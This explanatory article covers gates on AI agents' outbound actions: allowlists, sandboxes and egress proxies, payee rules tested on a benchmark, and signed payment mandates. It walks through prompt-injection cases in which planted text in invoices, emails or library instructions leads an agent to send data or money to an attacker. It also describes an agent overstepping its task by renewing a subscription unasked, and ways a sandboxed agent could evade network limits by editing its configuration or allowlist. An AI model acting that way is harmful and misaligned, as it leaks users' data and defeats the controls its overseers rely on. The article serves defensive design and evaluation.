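# How reliable are allowlists and approved-destination gates on AI agents' outbound actions?

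## What an outbound gate does and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model with tools attached and some freedom in how it uses them. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Some agents are chat assistants with access to a mailbox and a calendar, while others browse the web or write and run code inside a developer's project. Agents differ from plain chatbots because the software around the model carries out the actions it requests, such as sending an email.

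An outbound action is anything an agent does that sends data, money or a request to a party outside its own workspace, such as sending an email, making a payment or pushing code to a shared repository. Fetching a web page also counts, because the agent has to send the site the address it wants, and an address can carry extra text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who induces an agent to request an address containing, for example, the title of a private document can then read that title in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads.

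A gate is a check that allows, denies or refers an outbound action before it happens. The simplest kind compares the destination with an allowlist, which is a list of approved sites, addresses, recipients or payees. Anything absent from the list is off-list. The gate runs outside the model. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions shape what the model attempts, but they don't change what the program permits. A gate therefore still works when the model's judgment has gone wrong, which can happen in at least three ways.

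### The harms a gate is for

The harm that security writers discuss most is exfiltration, which OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) defines, in the US government's wording, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". With agents, the usual cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, to try to make the agent follow them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with the overnight email. One message, sent by an attacker, misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. Underhill's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) quotes a similar example from OpenAI involving tax documents.

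*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model can't simply ignore injected instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that properly because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts more text from everything in its prompt, and a sentence in a stranger's invoice arrives in the same form as a sentence from the user. Training the model to favour its real instructions and marking outside material as data both help, but David C doubts that either will ever fully fix the problem. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using on his behalf. OpenAI seems to agree. Nolan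 (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports the company's view that some of these attacks are probably here to stay.

If the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, the remaining option is to limit what that person can make it do. David C recommends safeguards that constrain the system's actions and contain no language model. The Frontier Model Forum reaches a similar conclusion by considering what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The email attack needs all three. Taking away the agent's mailbox or hiding strangers' emails from it would stop the attack, but either would remove most of the reason for having an email agent. Restricting outbound mail to approved recipients, one remedy the Forum suggests, would keep the agent more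 useful.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by taking an action nobody requested. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent infers that invoice processing depends on the subscription and tries to renew it. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent has enough initiative to continue but may not realise that it has gone beyond its task.

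An agent can also misread a harmless request and pick the wrong Keller from the address book, attach last year's file, or pay an invoice twice. The Frontier Model Forum treats such accidental harm as secondary to attacks, but it expects many of the same controls to help with it.

A list of approved destinations helps more against an attacker than against a mistaken or over-eager agent. An attacker needs to send the data somewhere he can collect it, usually a place the user has never dealt with. A mistaken or over-eager agent tends to act toward people and companies the user already deals with, and those are the ones on the list. OpenAI points out that in the renewal case, the vendor and the amount may both be permitted.

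### One email and three verdicts

Suppose a small business owner tells her AI agent to email the quarterly summary to her accountant. The agent can read her files and send mail, and its gate has a recipient allowlist that includes the accountant's address. To write the summary, the agent opens the quarter's invoices. One contains a line, which the owner didn't write and will probably never see, saying that a copy of all financial summaries must go to a second address for audit purposes. Suppose the agent follows this injected instruction. It then makes two requests to send the summary, one to each address.

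The gate checks each request separately. The accountant's address matches an entry, so the verdict is *allow*, and the message is sent without anyone having to approve it. The second address matches no entry. Under default-deny, the gate blocks anything not expressly permitted, so the verdict is *deny*. The message is not sent, and the agent receives a refusal. The third possible verdict is *ask*, in which case the gate holds the message and refers the request to a person or a second AI model for a decision.

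With *ask*, the owner's protection depends on the judgment of whoever answers. If she looks at the unfamiliar address and refuses, she prevents the leak and learns that something in her files is hostile. If she assumes the request is part of the accountant's routine and clicks yes, the summary goes out as it would have without a gate.

Real products let administrators write rules for all three verdicts, so the rules can conflict. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If an email gate used that order, a rule against all free webmail addresses would block messages to an accountant who uses one, even if her exact address were on the allowlist. This is crude, but it makes prohibitions easy to reason about, because nobody can override one by adding an ask or allow rule.

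The gate in this example only compared the recipient with a list. It did not check the summary, and it had no information about what the owner had asked for. If the agent had mistakenly attached the whole payroll to the accountant's message, the gate would still have returned *allow*.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A blocklist, by contrast, lets through everything that isn't on it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a documented list of specific elements that an organisation blocks as a matter of policy. If the attacker registered the planted address yesterday, no blocklist contains it yet, but an allowlist would stop it because it isn't listed.

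Denying access unless specified conditions permit it is a much older idea than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists it as a design principle called "fail-safe defaults" and credits it to a 1965 suggestion. Part of its appeal is that omissions are easier to notice. When an allowlist omits something users need, their work stops and they complain, whereas an omission from a blocklist draws no complaint because everything still works for them. US federal security controls apply the same rule to networks, and the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* covers both inbound and outbound traffic.

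Blocklists are still useful where nobody could list everything that should be allowed. IEEE, the engineering association, gives the example of an email provider, which cannot name every legitimate sender but can keep a list of known spam sources. Allowlists suit small, predictable sets that seldom change, such as the programs on an industrial control system. Agents fall on both sides of this division. A small firm's payees make a short, stable list, but the websites a research assistant might need next week do not. Much of the disagreement about gates comes from people having different agents in mind.

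Many systems combine allowlists with user approval. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using narrow allowlists for network traffic, asking the user about other connections, and enforcing a company-wide blocklist that individual users can't override.

### Two errors

A gate can let harm through, as when the summary reaches the attacker. It can also block legitimate work, as when the accountant changes firms and the owner asks for the summary to go to the new address, but nobody has updated the list.

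Shortening the list stops more harmful requests only if they could have passed through one of the removed entries. It also stops more harmless requests if those entries were in honest use. Suppose an office's agents send 1,000 emails in a month, one of them to the planted address, and the list covers 95 per cent of the 999 harmless ones. About 50 harmless emails are then off-list. If the security team trims the list until it covers 80 per cent, the figure rises to about 200. If the gate denies off-list requests, it blocks four times as much legitimate work as before. If it refers them to people for approval, they have about 200 harmless emails to review instead of about 50.

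The planted address was off the list both before and after the trim, so shortening the list adds no protection against this attack. It does mean that the person approving requests now sees the one dangerous request among 200 harmless ones. This can lead to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention because they must approve many requests and nearly all of them are harmless. OpenAI gives the same worry as a reason against strict lists of trusted sites, because frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

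Blocking outright avoids the questions but can lead people to work around the gate. OpenAI warns in its enterprise guide that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push employees toward tools the company governs less. An owner who can't get her assistant to email the new accountant may paste the summary into some other service, which the gate doesn't cover. Wrongly blocking a legitimate message can therefore lead to the kind of leak the gate was meant to prevent, so counting only the leaks that a strict gate stops will overstate how much safety it adds.

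### Four conditions for a reliable gate

A gate can keep both errors low only if the right destinations are on the list, every outbound path passes through the gate, off-list requests are judged well, and listed destinations cannot themselves cause the harm.

Whether an allowlist contains the right destinations depends partly on upkeep. One definition of an allowlist in NIST's glossary includes, besides the default-deny policy, a "clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions". Without such a process, the list becomes outdated and omits destinations such as the accountant's new address. The process can also be too easy. If one click creates a standing permission, which allows later matching actions without asking again, the list can grow without anyone reviewing it as a whole.

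The requirement that every path pass the gate is hard to meet because agents usually have several ways to reach the outside world. Even a perfect check on the assistant's email tool won't stop the assistant from sending the summary through a web request. Anthropic cautions that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool does not by itself prevent network access, since the agent may reach the same network from the command line. NVIDIA explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but if the call starts another program, the application can't monitor what that program does. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits on every process the agent might start. Gaps of this kind can go unnoticed because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of access controls in general, people doing normal work don't try the improper paths.

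Good decisions about requests to destinations outside the allowlist depend on the reviewer's attention and on what the approval question contains. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An owner who is asked only "Allow the assistant to use email?" can't tell whether the request is suspicious. If the question names the document and shows the full unfamiliar address, she has a fair chance of spotting a problem, though she still has to read it.

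The condition that listed destinations be harmless can fail in several ways. An intruder may have taken over the accountant's mailbox. A trusted website may redirect visitors elsewhere, and OpenAI notes that a check of only the first site can miss the final destination. An approved service may also do far more than its approver had in mind. For example, the same product may both search a company's support tickets and send messages to outsiders, and OpenAI argues that approving access to the product should not approve every action in it. In all of these cases the gate returns *allow* without asking the owner, so even a very careful owner gets no chance to review the action.

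## The case for fixed lists of sites, recipients and payees

Suppose a company builds an agent to copy customer records from its own database into Salesforce, an online sales system. The job needs two sites. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) uses much the same example to argue that the network should let such an agent reach only those two domains. If an attacker planted instructions in a customer's record and the agent tried to follow them, it still couldn't reach the attacker's site.

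Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, writes from a year of running a browser agent. Defences that rely on a model to spot planted instructions will miss some of them, and Vardanyan considers even a 1 per cent miss rate unacceptable for an agent with access to bank accounts and email. At that rate, an attacker who gets agents to read 500 poisoned pages can expect about five attacks to succeed. A fixed list has no comparable miss rate for off-list sites, because it applies the same rule to every request.

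Vardanyan supports this with reasoning and didn't test what the allowlist stops. The agent in the paper completed 45 of 53 challenges on a web benchmark, but that figure measures how well the agent works.

### Enforcement outside the model

A list protects against a deceived model only if the model can't influence the list or the facts the gate checks against it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a company's written policy into coded rules for an agent's tool calls. The resulting gate follows this principle by relying only on what the tools returned and what the user typed. If the agent says a customer has confirmed a booking change, the gate ignores that claim and checks for the customer's own message.

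Fixed rules are also easy to audit. A security team can read a list of 30 domains in a few minutes and ask why each one is there. It can also test the rules against old records before switching them on. Yu and colleagues did this by replaying their rules over transcripts of an agent that had worked without a gate. The replay, which needed no language model, showed that one rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

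Code enforces faulty rules as strictly as good ones. In the same project, a language model drafted the candidate rules, and it turned the instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. That included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy passed the project's checks. A plain list of domains or payees leaves much less room for such errors, though a mistyped entry will still block or admit the wrong party every time.

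Checking an action against a fixed rule takes almost no time or computation. Yu and colleagues report that their checks take microseconds. For comparison, they rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model reads the dialogue before each action that changes something. That system lengthened the average simulated conversation by 74 per cent and made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, and ran both systems themselves, but a string comparison should be much faster than a model call in any case. The larger burden of a list is the work of keeping it current, which running times don't measure.

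### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

In January 2026, the NVIDIA AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, published guidance on coding agents that divides controls into mandatory and recommended. The first of the three mandatory controls restricts network egress, meaning traffic that leaves the machine. The other two block the agent from writing files outside its workspace and from changing configuration files anywhere.

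NVIDIA has two harms in mind. One is exfiltration of the access tokens, login keys and unpublished source code that developers' machines tend to hold. The other is a remote shell, a connection through which an attacker types commands on the victim's machine. Both need a connection to a destination the attacker controls. If the agent's programs can't open one, an attacker who has deceived the model has to find another flaw before he gains anything.

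The team recommends narrow allowlists partly to keep manual approvals rare. It also recommends limiting which servers may look up domain names for the agent, because a lookup itself sends a small message outside. The guidance is expert judgment about priorities, based on the team's experience of attacks, and it gives no measured rates. That judgment fits the problem, because blocking the route out defeats many different tricks at once, while a filter for planted text has to deal with each new wording.

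### One request through Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the machine and over the network, shows how such a control works in practice. The version for developers' own computers is off by default. Suppose a developer has turned it on and asks the agent to install a library, which means fetching files from an online package registry.

The agent issues the install command, and the operating system starts it inside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that on Linux, the command runs in its own network space, with no connection to the real network. On a Mac, the system's built-in sandbox blocks every connection except one. These limits also cover any program the installer starts, so a script hidden in the library gets no more access than the installer.

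The remaining way out is a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It leads to an egress proxy, a server outside the agent's sandbox that enforces the allowlist on all the agent's network traffic. Claude Code sets the standard variables that tell common tools to send their traffic through the proxy. Tools that ignore those variables, as most database drivers do, can't connect even to approved sites.

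The proxy then compares the registry's hostname with the allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so on the first day the registry isn't on it and the command waits. Under the ordinary manual setting, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the connection. If she chooses "Yes", the host stays allowed for the rest of the session. A second option also saves the permission in her settings for future sessions. Both options conflict with the advice of NVIDIA's team, which recommends a fresh approval for every connection that breaks the isolation rules. An administrator or the developer can also set a strict allowlist, which refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

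Once the name has passed, the proxy looks up its numerical address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of the developer's own machine or the internal endpoint where cloud servers get their settings. This prevents an approved outside name from being used to reach internal systems. Otherwise, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

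Now suppose the library's instructions contain a planted line telling the agent to upload the project to an unfamiliar site. The agent may obey and issue the upload command. The command runs in the same sandbox, where the only way out is through the proxy, and the proxy stops it because the site is not on the list. Under the strict setting, the upload fails. Under the manual setting, the developer has to decide whether to allow a domain she has never heard of.

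Like Anthropic, Docker, which makes widely used software for isolating programs, sends its sandboxed agents' web traffic through a proxy that filters by domain. Docker also blocks other kinds of outside connection.

### Why network and file limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox with two boundaries, one around files and one around the network, and argued that neither works alone.

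Without the network boundary, a deceived agent could send an attacker any secret it can read. Claude Code's default settings restrict writing but let sandboxed commands read almost the entire computer. A developer can block access to particular files, but until she does, the network boundary is what prevents a deceived agent from sending her login keys to an attacker.

Without the file boundary, the agent could get around the network boundary. Many programs launch outside the sandbox and read a settings or startup file when they do. If a sandboxed command can change such a file, it can make a program outside the sandbox act for it later. It might also add a domain to its own allowlist. Anthropic's sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's configuration files, even inside the project folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely. The user can remove this protection only by turning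 off file isolation altogether.

This explains why NVIDIA's three mandatory controls belong together, although only one of them concerns the network. The team says that developers should not be able to approve an agent's changes to its configuration files and must make such changes by hand.

### What the 84 per cent figure measures

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's 2025 post. By default, Claude Code needs permission to change files or run most commands. With the sandbox on, it can run commands without a prompt as long as they stay inside the sandbox's boundaries.

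The figure measures the drop in prompts, and a gate that approved everything would cut prompts by 100 per cent without protecting anyone. To show a gain in safety, Anthropic would have to report how many harmful actions agents attempted with and without the sandbox, and how many succeeded, but it doesn't. It also doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or how much of the drop came from the network list rather than the file limits. The file limits may account for much of it, since the old prompts covered edits and commands of every kind.

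The figure is still some evidence against the objection that default-deny will overwhelm people with approval requests. At Anthropic, requests fell because a firm boundary let the company stop asking about actions inside it. The figure doesn't show whether people judge the remaining requests better when they have fewer to review.

Anthropic wrote in the 2025 post that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". It has since become more cautious. Its current documentation says that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary, and that users are responsible for allowing only trusted domains.

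### How much one entry admits

Two lists of equal length can differ greatly in what they allow, because an entry can be broad or narrow. GitHub, the code-hosting service, puts a firewall around its Copilot agent, which writes code on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's documentation, an administrator can enter either a domain or a full web address, and different rules apply to each.

A domain entry allows the domain and all its subdomains. In GitHub's example, an entry for packages.contoso.corp also allows prod.packages.contoso.corp, but not artifacts.contoso.corp, which isn't a subdomain of it. An entry for a full address allows only one scheme (such as https), one host, and one path with everything below it. An entry for the folder project-1 therefore lets the agent fetch project-1/tags/latest but not project-2 on the same server.

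| Entry | What it admits | What it still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | That host and all its subdomains | Neighbouring hosts under the same parent domain |
| A full web address | One scheme, one host, one path and its subfolders | Other folders on the same host, other schemes, all subdomains |

An administrator who enters a domain trusts whoever controls its subdomains, including subdomains that don't exist yet. That may be reasonable for a company's internal server, but it is much less reasonable for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, because one entry would admit every customer. Entering a specific address avoids this, but the entry breaks when someone reorganises the folders, and an administrator who has to keep repairing it may well decide to enter the domain instead.

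Claude Code's allowlist starts empty, but the firewall for GitHub's Copilot has a recommended allowlist on by default. It covers the package repositories of common operating systems, the registries for about a dozen programming languages, the main sources of ready-made software containers, certificate authorities, and the sites from which a testing tool downloads browsers. The hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub itself are always open. With a ready-made list, teams don't have to work out what an ordinary build requires, but most will trust a large set of public sites that nobody on the team chose. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) described options to drop the recommended list, add other hosts, or turn the firewall off, and such settings can now be made for an organisation or for an individual repository.

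Copilot works in the background and may have nobody to consult, so when the firewall blocks a request, GitHub doesn't ask for approval but adds a warning to the pull request, the page where the agent presents its code for review. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer learns of a suspicious attempt after the firewall has stopped it, which seems a better time to investigate than while a command is waiting for approval.

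### Limits on method, path and program

A fixed rule can check more than the destination. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, ties each approved destination to particular programs, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026). For example, the package installer could be allowed to reach the package registry while a script the agent just wrote is blocked. OpenShell can also distinguish GET requests, which fetch data from a server, from POST and PUT requests, which normally send data to it, so an administrator can let the agent read from a service without letting it upload there.

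Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes similar controls in the company's agent sandboxes. Customers write a short program that handles every outgoing request, and one example blocks and logs every request except GETs. The rules can also change during a job. An agent might have access to package sites while it gathers what it needs, then lose that access before it starts the main task. If it reads the untrusted material only after that point, the network will already be closed when it encounters any planted instructions. The administrator has to know the order of these steps in advance for this to work.

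A read-only rule makes it harder for an agent to leak private text but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can still include the text in a web address it requests. The rule works best with a short list of approved destinations.

A proxy must decrypt an encrypted request to check its path or method. OpenShell decrypts requests to the services an administrator marks. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt requests by default, so its list can only specify hostnames and ports. Decryption allows finer checks, but some organisations will reasonably prefer to do without it because it puts readable copies of all the decrypted traffic in one place and requires programs in the sandbox to accept the proxy's certificate.

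NVIDIA calls OpenShell the best tool for the purpose, and Cloudflare describes the added delay as extremely small, but neither company reports measurements.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An egress proxy can also keep passwords and access tokens away from the agent. Normally, a program that uses a private service holds a secret token and sends it with each request. An agent that holds the token can leak it, and an attacker who gets it can use it from his own computer, where no gate applies. With Cloudflare's method, the agent sends its request without a token, and the proxy adds the token if the destination is correct. NVIDIA's team recommends the same.

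Anthropic uses a variant when Claude Code runs in the cloud. The agent's git client, the standard tool for sharing code, holds a credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance whether the agent is pushing to the branch configured for the task, before attaching the real token and forwarding the request to GitHub.

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder for a secret and have the proxy substitute the real value. The user can name the hosts that should receive that value. Anthropic notes that if the user names none, the proxy sends it to any allowlisted host to which the command sends the placeholder. A long allowlist may then expose the secret to more parties than its owner intended.

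This protects the token from theft, but a deceived agent can still misuse the access while it works, because the proxy will attach the token to harmful requests to the right service as well as useful ones. The branch check in Anthropic's git proxy partly addresses this by limiting what the agent can do with that access.

### Recipient lists

A list of approved sites does little to control who receives an agent's email. An agent that sends mail through an online service connects to the same host whoever the recipient is, so a network allowlist that allows the service also allows mail to an attacker. To tell recipients apart, the gate has to check the recipient fields, including the copy fields, in the request to the mail tool. The same goes for chat services and banks.

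*Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a research paper on a prototype named Conseca, shows what such a check looks like in code. In one example, the rule for sending mail requires a recipient on the user's work list and a subject containing the word "urgent". Before each call, ordinary code checks whether the rule permits the tool and then whether each field matches its pattern. If a call fails the check, the agent gets the reason and may try something else, and it gives up after as many as ten failures. Conseca is not a fixed list, because a model writes new rules for each task, but an administrator could write the same rule once and leave it in place. Adding the email tool and a set of basic file commands took less than a day.

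Recipient lists have the same breadth problem as site lists. A rule that allows every address at the accountant's firm keeps working when staff change, but it also lets the summary go to the wrong person there. Allowing only one mailbox is safer but needs more upkeep.

A stricter arrangement lets the agent write drafts but has a person send them. This treats every message as an off-list request and relies on the person to check the recipient each time. That may be acceptable for someone who sends ten messages a day.

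Recipient lists have a clear rationale, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests them, but there appears to be no published evaluation of a working email agent that can only email a fixed list of recipients or only write drafts. Without that data, nobody can say how many leaks either restriction prevents or how much legitimate email it delays.

### A test of payee rules

The evidence is better for payments. Yu and colleagues tested a payee rule on the banking part of AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material it reads. Their rule let the agent pay only parties that the user had named or that already appeared in the account's transaction history. The history serves as a list of known payees, but the named parties depend on the user's request.

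The trial combined 16 user tasks with nine attack goals and ran each pairing twice, for a total of 288 runs. The attacker achieved his goal in 46.5 per cent of runs without a gate and in none with the rules in force. The agent still tried to pay him, but the gate blocked every call that would have sent money to his account.

| Banking test, same agent model | No gate | With the coded rules |
|---|---|---|
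| Attacks that reached their goal | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| User's task completed during an attack | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| User's task completed with no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Although no attack counted as successful, in 8 of the 288 runs the deceived agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone already in the transaction history. The rule permits such payments, and the benchmark does not count them as successful attacks because the attacker's account receives nothing. The account holder still loses money to the wrong party. With a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, Yu and colleagues again found no successful attacks, but 11 of 140 runs ended in such a payment.

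The last row of the table shows that the rules reduced task completion by 8.3 percentage points when nobody was attacking. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. In one task that contributed to the loss, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The rule can't distinguish a genuine new biller from a planted one, so it blocks both. Any business that receives a first invoice from a new supplier will have the same problem.

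A list made up only of past payees would be narrower than the rule in this trial, so it would let no more attacks through, but it would also refuse legitimate payments to any new party the user had named herself. Yu and colleagues did not test such a list. They do cite a similar result for Progent, an earlier system whose developers report that handwritten rules cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 per cent to zero. Yu and colleagues could not reproduce that result because Progent's public code doesn't include those rules.

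On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, which cover travel, Slack messaging and office work, at most 3.6 per cent of attacks succeeded under the rules. Almost all the legitimate work lost was in tasks where the agent had to find its target by reading. This is the nearest thing to a test of messaging limits, but it evaluates whole sets of rules, so it does not show the effect of a recipient list alone.

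All of these tests ran in simulation on a preprint's own system, with attacks from a public benchmark. They show that a payee rule written in code works as expected, but not how often it would refuse real users' payments.

### Signed payment mandates

A payee list on the user's computer protects her only if that computer enforces it. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, moves the check to the companies that handle the money. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. She may be asleep then, so she has to set the limits beforehand.

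She does so with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. The agent drafts it, and a screen that contains no language model shows it to her for approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this mandate "open" because it sets limits rather than specifying a purchase. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it fills in a closed mandate with the actual seller and price, signs it with its own key, and presents both mandates. The payment company that supplies the card credential must check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one. The specification requires this check to run in ordinary deterministic code, even if the company uses AI elsewhere.

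The limits can specify the permitted payees and cards, a range for the amount, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and the start and end dates for payments. The worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* permits one payee and amounts from zero to $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent's payment of $199 to that payee passes the payee and amount checks. A planted instruction to pay a different shop would fail the payee check, and one to spend $300 at the right shop would fail the amount check.

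A budget takes more work to enforce than a payee list. The verifier has to remember earlier payments, add them up and test whether

$$\text{spent so far} + \text{new amount} \le \text{budget}.$$

A $200 payment fails if $850 of a $1,000 budget is already spent, even if the payee and the amount are each acceptable on their own. Limits written in code also need agreed units. The AP2 page defines the minimum and maximum amounts as whole numbers of cents, but its short example for that limit gives a maximum of 100.50. An implementer who copied the example could set a limit a hundred times too low.

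AP2 also has a merchant-side *Checkout Mandate*, which lets the user restrict the merchants and the items in an order. A user can therefore let an agent spend $200 at a shop while limiting which items it can buy.

Signatures protect these limits from alteration only after the user approves them. Aviv (2026) analysed version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a payment reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the material the agent used beforehand. For example, a deceived agent could draft a mandate that names the wrong merchant, and the user might sign it.

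*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) claims that the AP2 specification leaves payee constraints unenforced. This seems to conflict with the published text, which requires the payee to appear in the allowed list and the credential provider to verify the constraints. The claim may be that the protocol sets these requirements but has no way to make a careless company follow them. Either way, the user relies on the diligence of companies she didn't choose. She also relies on them to take part, because under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only when both the merchant and the agent's platform have declared support.

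AP2's documentation describes rules and sample transactions but reports no trial of how many wrong payments the mandates prevent. Aviv's study lists 48 threats, which helps in finding weak points, but it does not estimate how often they would cause a loss.

### Caps on what listed payees can receive

When spending limits apply to each payee separately, adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend, even if no individual limit changes. An agent that may pay each of four suppliers up to $500 a month can spend $2,000 a month in total, and adding a fifth supplier raises that to $2,500. To guard against this, the payments service Dakota, according to its documentation, refuses to add a payee unless the rule also caps total spending or the number of payments. It treats replacing a payee as an addition because the new payee starts with an unused allowance. It always allows removals because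 they can only reduce what the agent may spend.

Dakota also counts payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made. Otherwise an agent could arrange several payments, each within the remaining budget, that together exceed it when they fall due.

Such ceilings limit losses that a payee list can't prevent. Yu and colleagues' agents made payments to known but wrong parties, all of which passed the payee rule. Adding strangers to the list or removing them would have made no difference. A monthly cap would not have detected the errors either, but it would have limited the loss.

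## The case for checking the request, the exact address or the data

An entry on a fixed list always applies. If the owner's accountant is on the list, the agent may write to the accountant even when the owner hasn't asked it to. If a website is on the list, the agent may open any page there, whatever the address contains. Some developers and researchers consider this too coarse. OpenAI checks whether the exact web address could contain something private. Three research groups compare the destination with the user's request and trace where the agent found the destination.

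### OpenAI's objections to trusted-site lists

OpenAI considered letting its agents open links only to well-known websites, and explained in January 2026 that this would help but leave two problems.

A trusted site may redirect the agent to an attacker's site. A redirect normally makes the agent's software open a new connection, so an egress proxy like Claude Code's would check the second hostname against the allowlist too. A check that runs only once, when the agent picks a link, would miss the redirect.

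The other objection is that people visit far more than a handful of famous sites, so a strict list would raise false alarms and people would learn to click through warnings. This is a good objection to a list for a browsing assistant that asks about every unlisted site, but a weak one for an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce. That agent needs only two sites, so its gate can refuse all others without asking anyone.

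### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's alternative doesn't depend on the site's reputation. The agent may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is already public.

A crawler first builds an index of public web addresses. It finds pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to fetch an address on its own, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the index. If the address is there, the agent loads the page or image without asking the user. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, and the user decides whether to open it.

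Because the crawler has never seen the user's data, an address in its index is unlikely to contain any. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to request an address on the attacker's site that ends with the title of a private document. Nobody has published that address, so it isn't in the index and the agent won't fetch it automatically. The attacker's home page may well be in the index, and the agent could open it without a warning, but its address would contain nothing from the user's files. A newly composed address would fail the check even on a famous site. The check is looser than a site list about who runs the site, but much stricter about the rest of the address.

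Checking the exact address against an index should also prevent most leaks through redirects. A trusted site can usually forward private text to an attacker only if the text is in the first address, and an address that contains private text won't be in the index.

OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, and the caution is justified. An agent reveals something merely by choosing which public page to open, as a person does by opening a page about a particular illness. One choice among 1,000 pages carries at most

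$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits},$$

which is about two random letters. A freely composed address can hold several sentences. The check therefore greatly reduces what a single request can leak, but not to zero.

The check still raises false alarms. A link to a shared document, a parcel's tracking page and an article published ten minutes ago may all be missing from the index, and the first two are common in email. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of addresses that match or the number of warnings users see, so readers can't tell whether the check interrupts people less than a list of trusted sites would.

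OpenAI's check is meant only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the addresses it fetches. The company says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, stop a site from trying to deceive the user or keep harmful instructions off the page. An agent could still read a planted instruction on a public page and carry it out by sending an email. OpenAI treats the check as one layer of defense alongside model training, product controls and monitoring.

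### Checking the information about to leave

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url. It is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The check covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research feature. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that asks for consent to unexpected communications.

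The reasoning comes from a standard security method of looking for a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent will read. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a gate at the sink can stop an attack even if nobody recognised the attack at the source.

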